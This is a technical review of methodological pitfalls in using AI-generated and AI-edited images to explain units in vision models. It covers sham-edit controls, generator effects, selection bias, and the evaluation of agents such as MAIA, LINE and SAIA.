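Many editors make faint changes across the whole picture because they work on a compressed version of it. InstructPix2Pix, for example, is built on Stable Diffusion v1.5, in which an encoder compresses the picture into a grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on this grid, and a decoder expands the result into a new picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version has 16,384. The decoder has to reconstruct the fine detail, so small lettering, fur and the grain of a photograph come back slightly different, even far from the edit.

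Image tools can also change the size of the picture. In the worksheet test, InstructPix2Pix turned every 1,024-pixel-square worksheet into a 512-pixel-square picture. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their editor sometimes returned pictures at a different resolution, and they suspect this lowered activations artificially. Vision models usually need input of a fixed size, so the original and the edited picture may be shrunk by different amounts before they reach the unit.

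Starting from a generated picture, as MAIA does, reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. The original has been through the decoder once, and editing it adds a pass through the encoder and a second pass through the decoder.

### Using a sham edit as a control

A sham edit is a control like a sham operation in medicine, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the step that is supposed to help. It should use the same settings and output size as the real edit.

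Take a photograph of a dog in a bow tie, with invented activations:

| Picture | Activation | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 5.0 | |
| Sham edit, bow tie still there | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Real edit, bow tie replaced | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Without the sham edit, the agent would credit the bow tie with the whole fall of 2.0. But the editor lowers the activation by 1.2 even when the bow tie stays, so the bow tie accounts for only

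2.0 − 1.2 = 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8.

The original's activation cancels out, so the relevant comparison is between the two edited pictures. The subtraction assumes that the editor's disturbance lowers the activation by the same number of points in both. If the disturbance instead lowers it by a fixed percentage, it is better to calculate the percentage drop from the sham edit to the real one, which is 21%, compared with 40% when measured from the original. On either assumption, the bow tie matters much less than it first seemed to.

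One sham edit is not enough, because image editors give different results each time. Suppose the agent runs each edit six times. The sham edits lower the activation by 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, and the real edits lower it by 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6. The averages are still 1.2 and 2.0, but comparing one real edit with one sham edit could have given an effect anywhere from −0.5 to 2.2. With all twelve edits, the 95% confidence interval for the bow tie's effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the result applies to only one photograph.

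The agent also has to choose a sham edit, and the simplest is an instruction to return the picture unchanged. This shows the effect of encoding, decoding and resizing, but editors don't always leave the content of the picture intact. Sugiyama and colleagues' worksheets included two tasks in which the correct response was to add nothing. In a larger run with FLUX.2 Klein, 94 outputs contained no unwanted answer but damaged the printed worksheet enough to fail a stricter check.

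However, an instruction to change nothing may disturb the picture less than a real edit does. To replace a bow tie, the editor has to generate new fabric and blend it with the surrounding fur, which it doesn't do when it returns a near copy. An estimate of the disturbance based on the sham edit would then be too low, and the bow tie would look more important than it is.

A closer match is a sham edit that changes something irrelevant of about the same size, such as the dog's name tag. The opposite risk is that the unit may respond to name tags, in which case the sham edit removes part of the effect under study. It helps to run both kinds of sham edit, because if they give similar activations, the choice between them matters little.

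### LINE's test by removing the labelled object

For a sample of units in ResNet-50, LINE took photographs that strongly activated each unit and had Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 edit them with the instruction "Remove the {concept} from the image", where {concept} was the unit's label. MAIA's manual forbids this kind of instruction, although LINE's editor is much newer than MAIA's.

Zaigrajew and colleagues do not describe a sham edit, but they publish failures as well as successes. For unit 168, the editor failed to remove the object from two of the photographs. For unit 489, most removals worked, but the editor also altered unrelated things, and the activation rose in one of the six photographs. They conclude that someone has to inspect the edited pictures by hand.

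A control was especially important here because the photographs were chosen for activating the unit unusually strongly. Such strong activation often depends partly on incidental details, such as a particular texture or angle of light. If an image editor redraws these details more or less at random, the activation is more likely to fall than to rise, even if the labelled object stays. A sham edit, which redraws the same photographs but keeps the labelled object, would have measured this fall.

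The missing control matters less when the fall in activation is larger. For the volcano and the steam train, the activation fell to near zero. Editing alone seems unlikely to have caused this unless the editor badly damaged the picture, which an inspection would show, so these results are fairly good evidence that the removed objects mattered. Smaller falls, such as the one after the editor altered or removed a barometer, are much weaker evidence, because ordinary disturbance from editing might account for them.

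Even a very large fall in activation doesn't prove that the label is right. When the editor removes a steam train, it may also remove the smoke and perhaps the wagons, and the unit might respond to any of these. Replacing the steam train with a diesel one would test the label more precisely.

### Covering and pasting instead of editing

An agent can avoid some of these problems by covering part of a photograph with a square, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in their study with human participants. The result then doesn't depend on whether an image editor followed the instruction. A simple control is to put a square of the same size and colour elsewhere in the picture.

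But covering part of a picture with a square adds four straight edges and a flat patch, which may affect a unit that responds to edges or plain surfaces. Covering also can't add horns to a horse or turn a red bus blue. It works best for finding which part of a picture causes the unit's response, while an edit is better for finding what about that part matters.

Cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another lies somewhere between the two. Rott Shaham and colleagues cite Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell's work on automated copy-and-paste attacks as a precedent for MAIA's experiments on images. Every pixel can come from a real photograph, and everything outside the pasted area stays unchanged. The agent can also put antelope horns on a horse without relying on an editor to draw them.

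Pasted objects often have the wrong size, lighting or perspective, and their outlines can leave a visible seam. As a control, the agent can paste a different object of the same size in the same place. If antelope horns raise a unit's activation and a pair of branches with a similar outline does not, the seam is unlikely to be the cause. However, pasting can remove an object only by covering it with something else, and the agent needs a suitable photograph to cut from.

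Some editors are now designed to limit their changes to part of the picture. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) presents a method that identifies the region an instruction concerns and protects the rest at several steps, which reduces unintended changes. This protection applies to the compressed version of the picture, so the decoder still redraws every pixel at the end.

An agent can combine the methods to get closer to the precision of covering a square of the image. It asks an editor to replace the bow tie, then cuts out the changed region and pastes only that into the original photograph. The background stays exactly the same, and any traces of the editor are confined to the area around the dog's neck. The agent still needs a sham edit, cut out and pasted back with the same outline, so that both pictures have the same seam.

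## Do vision models respond to generated images as they do to photographs?

An agent can request a picture of a coffee mug, get a flawless one and still record a misleading activation, because the unit may respond to something else about the picture. The most direct check for this generator effect covers only the output scores of classifiers, but the evidence for units inside a network is indirect.

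### CoSy's comparison on output scores

Before relying on generated images in their CoSy benchmark, Kopf and colleagues tested how four classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs respond to them. Three were convolutional networks (ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet) and one was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). For each classifier, they picked 50 classes at random and generated 50 pictures per class with Stable Diffusion XL. They then compared the class's output score on those pictures with its score on photographs of the same class.

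The median score was slightly higher for generated images than for photographs in all four classifiers. For the "coffee mug" score in ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Kopf and colleagues call the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it.

That is a weak standard, because the standard deviation describes how much the difference varies from class to class, and the uncertainty of the average over 50 classes is about a seventh as large (1/√50). An average half a standard deviation above zero would pass the test and still be clearly different from zero. The check makes a large shift common to all classes unlikely, but individual classes could still shift substantially in either direction.

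The comparison also doesn't control for content. A generated close-up of a mug probably shows it larger and with less clutter than a typical ImageNet photograph. If this framing raises the score while some flaw in the generated texture lowers it, the two effects could nearly cancel, leaving a small overall difference.

Kopf and colleagues also measured how closely generated images resemble photographs of the same ImageNet class, and how closely they resemble one another. They used the cosine similarity of the images' CLIP features, which has a maximum of 1. SDXL is Stable Diffusion XL, and Stable Cascade is another openly available generator.

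| Prompt | SDXL, to photographs | Stable Cascade, to photographs | SDXL, to one another | Stable Cascade, to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| a painting of [concept] | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| photo of [concept] | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| realistic photo of [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| realistic photo of a close up of [concept] | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

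Apart from the painting prompt, neither the wording nor the generator makes much difference to the similarity to photographs. The differences are at most 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best wording also depends on the subject. For scenes from Places365, "photo of" did slightly better than the close-up prompt.

The generators differ more in variety. Stable Cascade's pictures of a class are much more alike than SDXL's, and the SDXL prompt whose pictures come closest to ImageNet photographs also gives the least varied pictures. This matters for an agent that averages over a handful of images, because five near-copies of one mug can give very consistent activations from which the agent learns little about mugs in general.

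### Why inner units may behave differently

In networks such as ResNet18, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its weight for that class and b is a constant. Suppose that each unit's activation shifts by δᵢ when the image is generated. The score then shifts by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …,

which can be zero even when the individual shifts are large. If one unit has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.5, and generated images raise both activations by 2.0, the score doesn't change at all. A unit whose weight for "coffee mug" is close to zero can also shift a great deal without affecting the mug score. An agent studying either of these units would meet a generator effect that CoSy's check could not detect.

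Differences between generated images and photographs may affect units in early layers more, because these units tend to respond to edges, colours and fine texture, which image software reproduces imperfectly. The differences in activation that an agent has to interpret are also smaller in these layers. Rott Shaham and colleagues report results by layer for MAIA's labels, using generated images that should activate the unit and neutral ones that should not. In the last block of ResNet-152, the average activation was 7.10 for the first set and 1.74 for the neutral set. In the first block, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69, and in the first block of CLIP's image encoder they were 2.10 and 2.07.

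A generator effect of 0.2 would hardly matter in ResNet-152's last block. In the first block, it would be twice the difference between the two sets, so an agent that compared generated images with photographs there could mistake the generator effect for a response to the concept. Prompted pictures may be a poor way to test early units, whoever writes the label. MAIA's labels for these units might have been poor, which would explain the small differences, but people's labels did even worse in ResNet-152's first block, averaging 0.46 on the images that should activate the unit and 0.64 on the neutral ones.

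Zaigrajew and colleagues compared generators on inner units, though not with photographs. They ran LINE on 100 random units from the layer just before the output scores of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, using Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 tended towards photographic realism, while those from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev looked more stylized, with FLUX.1-dev the most cinematic. Reassuringly, activations did not differ significantly between the generators despite these differences in style. However, the comparison used the best concept that LINE found with each generator, which may not have been the same concept. It could therefore miss a generator that slightly lowered every activation but led the search to a better concept. It also would not detect whether all three generators raised activations above those for photographs by a similar amount.

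LINE could supply the missing measurement, since it scores ten ImageNet classes on both photographs and generated images before its search begins. The differences between these scores would estimate the generator effect for an inner unit, apart from differences in content. The five classes that LINE picks at random would give the fairer estimate. It picks the other five because their photographs scored highest, so some of those scores are high partly by luck and would probably fall on any new images.

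### Classifiers often do better on generated images

Classifiers often make fewer mistakes on generated images than on photographs, which would be surprising if the generated images were simply unlike the photographs they learned from. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet's photographs labelled 71.11% of generated images correctly, against 57.67% of new photographs. The study's generators, ADM and StyleGAN-XL, had also learned from ImageNet, so their images may have resembled the classifier's training photographs unusually closely.

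The gap was even larger with a text-to-image model. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on images from Google's Imagen. They counted a failure when the correct label was not among the classifier's top three guesses.

| Class | Failures on generated images | Failures on ImageNet photographs |
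|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples than photographs show. A photograph labelled "crayfish" may show half the animal, out of focus, on a plate beside a lemon, while a prompt for a crayfish usually produces a whole one in the middle of the frame. The gap between models' responses to generated images and to photographs therefore probably comes more from what the images show than from generated texture. An agent that tests a unit only on generated images like these will overestimate how reliably the unit responds to crayfish in ordinary photographs.

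Images that look more typical can still misrepresent the real world. Wiles and colleagues found that 9 in a sample of 100 crayfish generated by Imagen were blue, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature. Blue crayfish probably attract photographers and so appear often online. A unit that responds to blue would respond to some of these pictures, and so could appear to respond slightly to crayfish.

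Results also depend on the generator. When Wiles and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 the same prompt for a fly, the classifier labelled only 18 of 30 pictures as flies. That figure counts only the classifier's first guess, so it isn't directly comparable with Imagen's 0.48%, but the stricter criterion probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Comparing a model's responses to generated images and photographs requires a baseline, because classifiers also behave differently on different sets of photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set whose makers tried to follow ImageNet's original procedure. Classifiers were still less accurate on it, and the leading explanation was a slight difference between the two sets of photographs. Part of any gap between generated images and photographs would therefore also appear with a new set of photographs.

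Wiles and colleagues measured the distance between sets of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score that compares the average and spread of a classifier's internal features. Lower scores mean more similar sets. ImageNet's training photographs scored 2.3 against its test photographs. Two sets of generated images that had fooled classifiers scored 48.3 and 53.9, and ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, scored 56.6. By this measure, some real photographs are further from ordinary ImageNet than these generated images are. All three distant sets contain only hard cases, so part of their distance comes from unusual content.

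Generated images can also be hard for vision models to classify if they are selected for difficulty. *ImageNet-D* (2024) is a test set of diffusion images that several models had all misclassified. Models that weren't used to select the images, including CLIP, were also less accurate on them, and accuracy fell further when more models were used for selection. But people had to check the images first, because some didn't show the object named in the prompt.

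*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) compared classifiers trained on 1.2 million generated images with classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The classifiers trained only on generated images did worse on new photographs, so the generated images did not cover everything in the real ones. They did hold useful information about the classes, because adding them to the real images improved performance.

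### Differences that people can't see

A reviewer's judgment that an agent's pictures look realistic is weak evidence that a network responds to them as it does to photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell photographs from pictures made with Midjourney. The pictures were deliberately difficult, and people were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

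Networks trained for the same task do far better. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that most of the classifiers it tested distinguished photographs from diffusion images with over 98% accuracy, and could do so from any part of the picture.

An agent can't easily remove the difference by degrading its images. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) blurred, cropped and shrank real and generated images, converted some to outlines, and trained new classifiers on each altered version. A classifier could still tell real handwritten digits from generated ones 80% of the time after heavy blurring. For faces, accuracy fell to about chance only when the alterations removed most of the visible content, such as shrinking the images from 256 by 256 pixels to 4 by 4.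 Rafi and colleagues conclude that generated images differ from real ones at every level, from fine texture to overall layout.

These networks were trained to detect the difference, but the models that agents study usually were not, so it matters more whether the difference shows up in the features of a model trained for something else. In 2023, Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues showed that it does in CLIP's features, by building a detector on them without retraining CLIP. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) includes results for a detector labelled UFD, apparently the same one. After training on ImageNet photographs and images made by ADM, it was right 85.8% of the time on ADM's images and 79.9% on those of an early Stable Diffusion model, compared with 50% for guessing. In *CLIP Embeddings for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a small classifier on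 CLIP's features reached about 95% accuracy on a collection of tiny pictures, half of them generated.

CLIP's features therefore carry information about whether an image is generated, or at least about content that differs between the generated images and the photographs. A detector can add up many small shifts, so it can work even if no single unit responds very differently to generated images. Suppose that 500 units each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation on generated images, and vary independently. The best combination of them separates the two sets of images by 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, enough for a detector to be right about 87% of the time. A shift that small would hardly matter to an agent studying one of those units. But a few units with very large shifts could produce the same accuracy, and an agent can't tell from the detection results whether it is studying one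 of them.

Different generators also leave different traces in their images. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that a detector called NPR learned to recognise images from ProGAN with 99.9% accuracy, but was right only 55.4% of the time on images from R3GAN, a newer generator. The accuracy of another detector, CLIPDetection, fell from 93.5% on ProGAN to 69.5% on StyleGAN-XL. If an agent's designers measure a small generator effect with one generator, they therefore need to measure it again when they switch to another.

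### Failures found on generated images and checked on photographs

The most practical test is whether a conclusion drawn from generated images holds for photographs. Wiles and colleagues built an automatic search for classifier mistakes that works much as an agent does. Imagen generates pictures of a class, such as flies, and the classifier labels them. A captioning model then describes the mislabeled pictures, and Imagen generates new ones from that description. If the classifier makes the mistake more often on these, something in the description may be causing it.

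For a ResNet-50, the search found that adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the rate at which the classifier mistook flies for bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%. Adding "it is in a net" raised the rate at which it mistook crayfish for chainlink fences from 0.00047% to 1.73%. Wiles and colleagues then tested 30 pictures per prompt from DALL-E 2 and 30 photographs per search from Google Image Search. On the DALL-E 2 pictures, adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from zero to four. On the photographs, the counts rose from zero to two for flies and from zero to four for crayfish.

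Both counts on photographs changed in the predicted direction, but they are so small that chance could explain either result. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives p = 0.49 for the flies and p = 0.11 for the crayfish.

A larger check covered 36 more mistakes. Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 photographs for each search and ran them through five versions of ResNet-50. Six of the 36 mistakes appeared on the photographs, and all six became more common when the photograph matched the description. The other 30 never appeared, with or without the described feature. Four of the six show how much the rates can differ between generated images and photographs:

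| Mistake | Added description | Generated images, without → with | Photographs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin labelled as hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon labelled as agama | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse labelled as submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
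| Lighter labelled as candle | with a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

In these cases, the effect had the same direction on photographs as on generated images, but it was smaller. The flame made the "lighter" mistake about eight times as common on generated images, raising its rate to over 40%, but four times as common on photographs, where the rate stayed below 3%.

Wiles and colleagues think the other 30 mistakes did not appear because there were too few photographs. This is convincing for rare mistakes. For example, the search found that the model mistook a banana floating against a black background for a toucan in 0.047% of generated images, so the mistake would be unlikely to appear in 100 photographs.

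Chance doesn't explain why most of the common mistakes were missing from photographs. Nine of the 36 mistakes occurred on more than 10% of generated images with the added description, and only three of those nine appeared on photographs. The other six included a white, fluffy feather boa labelled as a Maltese dog (41.67%) and a white envelope with a red dot labelled as a ping-pong ball (75%). If a mistake occurred on 10% of matching photographs, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

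Either the photographs did not match the descriptions, or the classifier responds differently to the generated versions. A mismatch is quite likely for the envelope, because an image search may ignore the red dot. The search for mistakes also selected descriptions with high failure rates on Imagen's pictures, so it favoured any peculiarities of those pictures that cause the classifier to fail. An agent that looks for high activations selects images in the same way.

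### A generated plate in the grass

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found a mistake of the second kind and traced its cause. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled only 2% of the pictures correctly. The pictures matched the prompt, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that grass prevents the classifier from detecting plates.

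The classifier failed on the generated images of plates in the grass because the plates were empty. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. Vendrow and colleagues made new pictures with a version of the generator adapted to ImageNet. On these, the classifier's accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and used the classifier's labels to confirm that the missing food caused the failure.

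A generated control would have helped an agent here. If the agent had also requested images of plates on a table, it would have got more empty plates and more mistakes, and could have seen that grass was not the main problem. Comparing the plates in the grass with ImageNet photographs would have led it to the false conclusion that grass was the main problem.

Vendrow and colleagues adapted the generator with textual inversion, which learns a new "word", stored as a list of numbers, for each ImageNet class. The method keeps the generator's own settings fixed and adjusts these numbers until the generator is as good as possible at removing noise from the class's training photographs. The new word for "plate" then stands for plates as they appear in ImageNet, and the researchers can use it in prompts such as "a photo of a [plate] in the grass". They also used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't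 seem to show the object or the setting, which removed about a fifth of the pictures made for "in the grass".

This brings generated images closer to the photographs that a claim is about, but it makes causal tests harder. Images generated with the word learned from ImageNet's plates show food as well as plates. That was useful because the researchers wanted to change only the background. An agent testing whether a unit responds to the plate or to the food would have to separate them again, as Vendrow and colleagues did when they asked for empty plates.

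### MAIA on a model trained with generated images

MAIA's most impressive practical result avoids most of these problems because the tested model learned its task from generated images. Every picture in Spawrious came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA generates its images with v1.5. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to name four dog breeds using 22,810 Spawrious pictures in which each breed tends to appear against its own background. The model named the breed correctly in 73.1% of test pictures with the backgrounds switched.

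The researchers wanted to keep only the units that respond to the dog. They first reduced the 512 units in the last layer to the 50 most informative, using L1 regularization, which pushes the weights of less useful units to zero during fitting. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and chose 22. A simple classifier fitted to pictures with the original bias, using only those 22 units, was right 83.7% of the time.

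| Units used | Number of units | Pictures used to fit the classifier | Accuracy with backgrounds switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original model | 512 | Biased | 0.731 |
| Chosen by regularization | 50 | Biased | 0.779 |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | Biased | 0.705 |
| Chosen by regularization | 22 | Biased | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Biased | 0.837 |
| Chosen by regularization | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

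Of the 10.6-point gain, 4.8 points came from the first step, before MAIA was used, and 5.8 came with MAIA's selection of units. Which units were selected mattered more than how many, since random sets of 22 did worse than all 50. A small set of balanced pictures, in which breed and background vary separately, gave an even better result without an agent (last row), so MAIA is most useful when no such pictures are available.

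This is good evidence that an agent can use generated images to find units that depend on the background. The test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of MAIA's labels, and a wrong choice of units would have lowered the accuracy. But two versions of the same generator produced the training pictures, the test pictures and the images in MAIA's experiments. The model had learned from pictures with this generator's textures, lighting and typical dogs, so MAIA's images were close to what the model's units normally receive.

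A model trained only on photographs has no such match. Suppose one of its units responds to fur texture, and the generator draws fur less sharply in snow than in a jungle. The unit would activate less on the snow pictures, and MAIA might reject it as dependent on the background, although it would respond equally strongly to photographs of dogs in both places. The generator's tendencies could mislead MAIA too, as the empty plates show. In Spawrious, the same tendencies shaped the training pictures, so such a mismatch is much less likely.

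The 83.7% accuracy also applies only to generated images of dogs. Rott Shaham and colleagues chose Spawrious because it is harder than Waterbirds and CelebA, two common tests of the same problem that use photographic images. Repeating the experiment on either of those would show how much of MAIA's 5.8-point gain remains when the tested model has learned from photographs but the agent's images are still generated.

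## Can generated images confirm the explanation an agent drew from them?

An agent that reaches an explanation using generated images usually checks it by generating more. The new images can show that the first result was not due to chance. But the same kind of software makes both sets, so a quirk of the software that misled the agent the first time can also make the wrong explanation pass the check.

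### Picking the highest activation

MAIA's design increases the risk of mistakes like the label it based on a single underwater picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues instructed the agent to update its hypotheses only when activations rise. They also gave it an experiment log that can include a reminder to keep experimenting while activations are below a threshold set by the exemplar tool. The reminders stop once a picture exceeds the threshold, which is when the agent should repeat the experiment.

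In any series of experiments, some picture has to come out highest. Suppose a unit has no preference among the pictures an agent tries, and its activations vary at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of n activations is

E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the density of the distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. This gives 1.2 for five pictures, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for 40. An agent that tries 40 pictures should therefore expect one about 2.2 standard deviations above average, even though nothing in it matters to the unit. The cure is cheap. If the agent runs the same prompt again with new starting noise, a lucky picture's successors will average about 0.

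The underwater picture's high activation is unlikely to be luck alone, because it exceeded those of the exemplars as well as MAIA's other pictures. The top exemplar is the highest of 50,000 photographs, which in this example would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. If generated pictures behaved like photographs chosen at random, the best of 40 would beat all 50,000 photographs less than 0.1% of the time (40/50,040). Either something in the picture excited the unit or the generator raised the activation. If the generator raised activations by two standard deviations, the chance would be about 40%. Generating pictures without the water would distinguish these explanations. Repeating the underwater prompt wouldn't, since the high activation would return in either case.

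LINE averages each score over five pictures, which makes the scores less noisy, but it then picks the best of about 20 concepts. If the unit responded equally to all of them, the winner would still score about 0.8 standard deviations too high (1.87/√5). In the published run for unit 1255, "weightlifting" scored 1.46 and the runner-up scored 0.88. The language model also proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell" a second time, which could have shown how much a score varies between batches. But Zaigrajew and colleagues fix the generator's random seeds for each concept, so LINE got the same pictures and scores.

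### How researchers score a finished description

New images remove most of the error that comes from picking a lucky winner. To score MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues used a predictive test with four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads three descriptions of a unit, from MAIA, from a person and from MILAN, the older captioning method. For each, it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images, 42 prompts in all.
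2. A second copy of GPT-4 takes each label and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst, from all 42.
3. A text-to-image model generates the pictures.
4. The tested model returns the unit's activation for each one.

For the description "intricate masks", the first set included a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral set included a red bus and a field of flowers. On ResNet-152, the images that should activate the unit averaged 2.99 for MILAN's labels, 3.50 for MAIA's and 4.15 for people's. The neutral images averaged between 1.33 and 1.42. The difference between the two sets depends heavily on the layer:

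| Part of ResNet-152 | Units | MILAN | MAIA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| All | 100 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |

MAIA's overall lead over MILAN is 0.60, and nearly all of it comes from block 4, which has 30% of the units and a lead of 1.99. In blocks 1 and 2, none of the labels predicted much. In block 3, people's labels did much better than MAIA's, so a good label can score well on the test there. But MAIA's labels were no real improvement on MILAN's in that block, even though MAIA runs experiments and MILAN doesn't.

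For DINO, the published averages don't match the published results for its layers. On images that should activate the unit, people's labels average about 2.75 across the layers, but the published average is 1.97. The near-tie with MAIA's 1.93 may therefore be a mistake.

The neutral images make the test easy to pass. A label such as "faces" would also separate masks from buses, so a large difference shows that a label is in the right area, not that it is exact. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods and is informative only if those methods lead to relevant prompts.

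CoSy instead compares generated pictures with photographs, so both of its scores, AUC (where 0.5 is chance) and MAD, include any generator effect. If a unit doesn't respond to the concept and both sets of activations are normal with the same spread, a generator effect of g standard deviations would by itself produce an AUC of Φ(g/√2), which is 0.76 for g = 1 and 0.92 for g = 2.

Kopf and colleagues scored output units with their true class names and then with randomly chosen classes. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 with the true names and 0.47 with the random ones. If the generator raised every output score, the random names would have scored above 0.5. A large generator effect common to all pictures is therefore unlikely, at least for output scores.

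During a run, SAIA tests its own conclusions on ten generated images that should score high and ten that should score low. For this test, it also receives ten natural exemplars, with instructions to look for systematic differences between them and the generated images, but only the generated images determine whether the conclusion passes. To score the final conclusion, Li and colleagues generate another ten images of each kind and count how often the prediction of "high" or "low" is right.

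An agent that can retry a test until it passes will sometimes pass by luck. If the threshold were 15 correct predictions out of 20, a worthless conclusion would pass about 2% of the time, but ten independent attempts would raise the chance to 19%. Li and colleagues ran ten agents that didn't check themselves and kept whichever conclusion scored best. SAIA still scored higher, so extra attempts alone don't explain its advantage.

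### Labels that are right but incomplete

Pictures generated from a label can show that the thing it names is enough to activate the unit, but not that nothing else activates it. Suppose a unit responds to bow ties and to butterflies, and the agent's label is "bow ties". Every generated bow tie activates the unit, every red bus and field of flowers leaves it inactive, and the label gets a perfect score. The test would reveal the omission only if a butterfly appeared in the neutral set, and nobody who believed the label would have a reason to ask for one. MAIA's predictive test could include a butterfly if a rival description mentioned it. CoSy's control photographs may include some butterflies, but too few to change the score much.

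In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether scores like these respond to such errors. They took correct labels, either removed them from some images that should have them or added them to images that shouldn't, and checked whether the score fell. In four of their experimental settings, MAD fell in at least 99% of cases when they added wrong labels, but in only 45% to 50% when labels were missing, which is no better than chance. In two other settings, it passed both tests about 95% of the time or more. They tested two versions of AUC, with the roles of label and activation swapped, and each failed one of the tests in the same four settings. The ordinary correlation between label and activation passed both tests at least 97% of the time in every setting.

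The failure with missing labels is another case of the butterfly problem. A unit's mean activation on pictures of bow ties hardly changes when the label leaves out half of what the unit responds to.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAIA. They built ten models, each with a score that depended on two attributes. Five responded fully only when both were present. For example, one bench detector responded fully only to wooden benches on a beach. For the other five, either attribute was enough, so a bench detector of this kind would respond fully to a wooden bench anywhere or to any bench on a beach.

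| Models that need | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes (AND) | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| | MAIA | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either attribute (OR) | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| | MAIA | 60% | 40% | 0% |

SAIA's self-check helps with the first kind of model. If the agent concludes that the score depends on wood, most of its generated wooden benches will be away from a beach and score low, so the conclusion fails the check and the agent has to look further. With the second kind, all the wooden benches score high, so the conclusion passes unless several benches in the other set happen to be on a beach.

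Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on OR models because it stops after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of the four failures, since SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. For the bench detector, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. So it also had trouble telling the cause apart from features that often occur with it. With only five models of each kind, the difference between four successes and one success could be due to chance (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test).

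### LINE's labels on generated images and photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues' test on photographs is less favourable to LINE than CoSy is. The photograph test correlates a unit's activations with SigLIP's ratings of how well each photograph fits the label. They averaged the results over 100 units per model. The table compares LINE with Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), an older method that captions cropped exemplars and has a language model summarise the captions.

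| Tested model | Training images | AUC, LINE | AUC, DnD | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| ResNet18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
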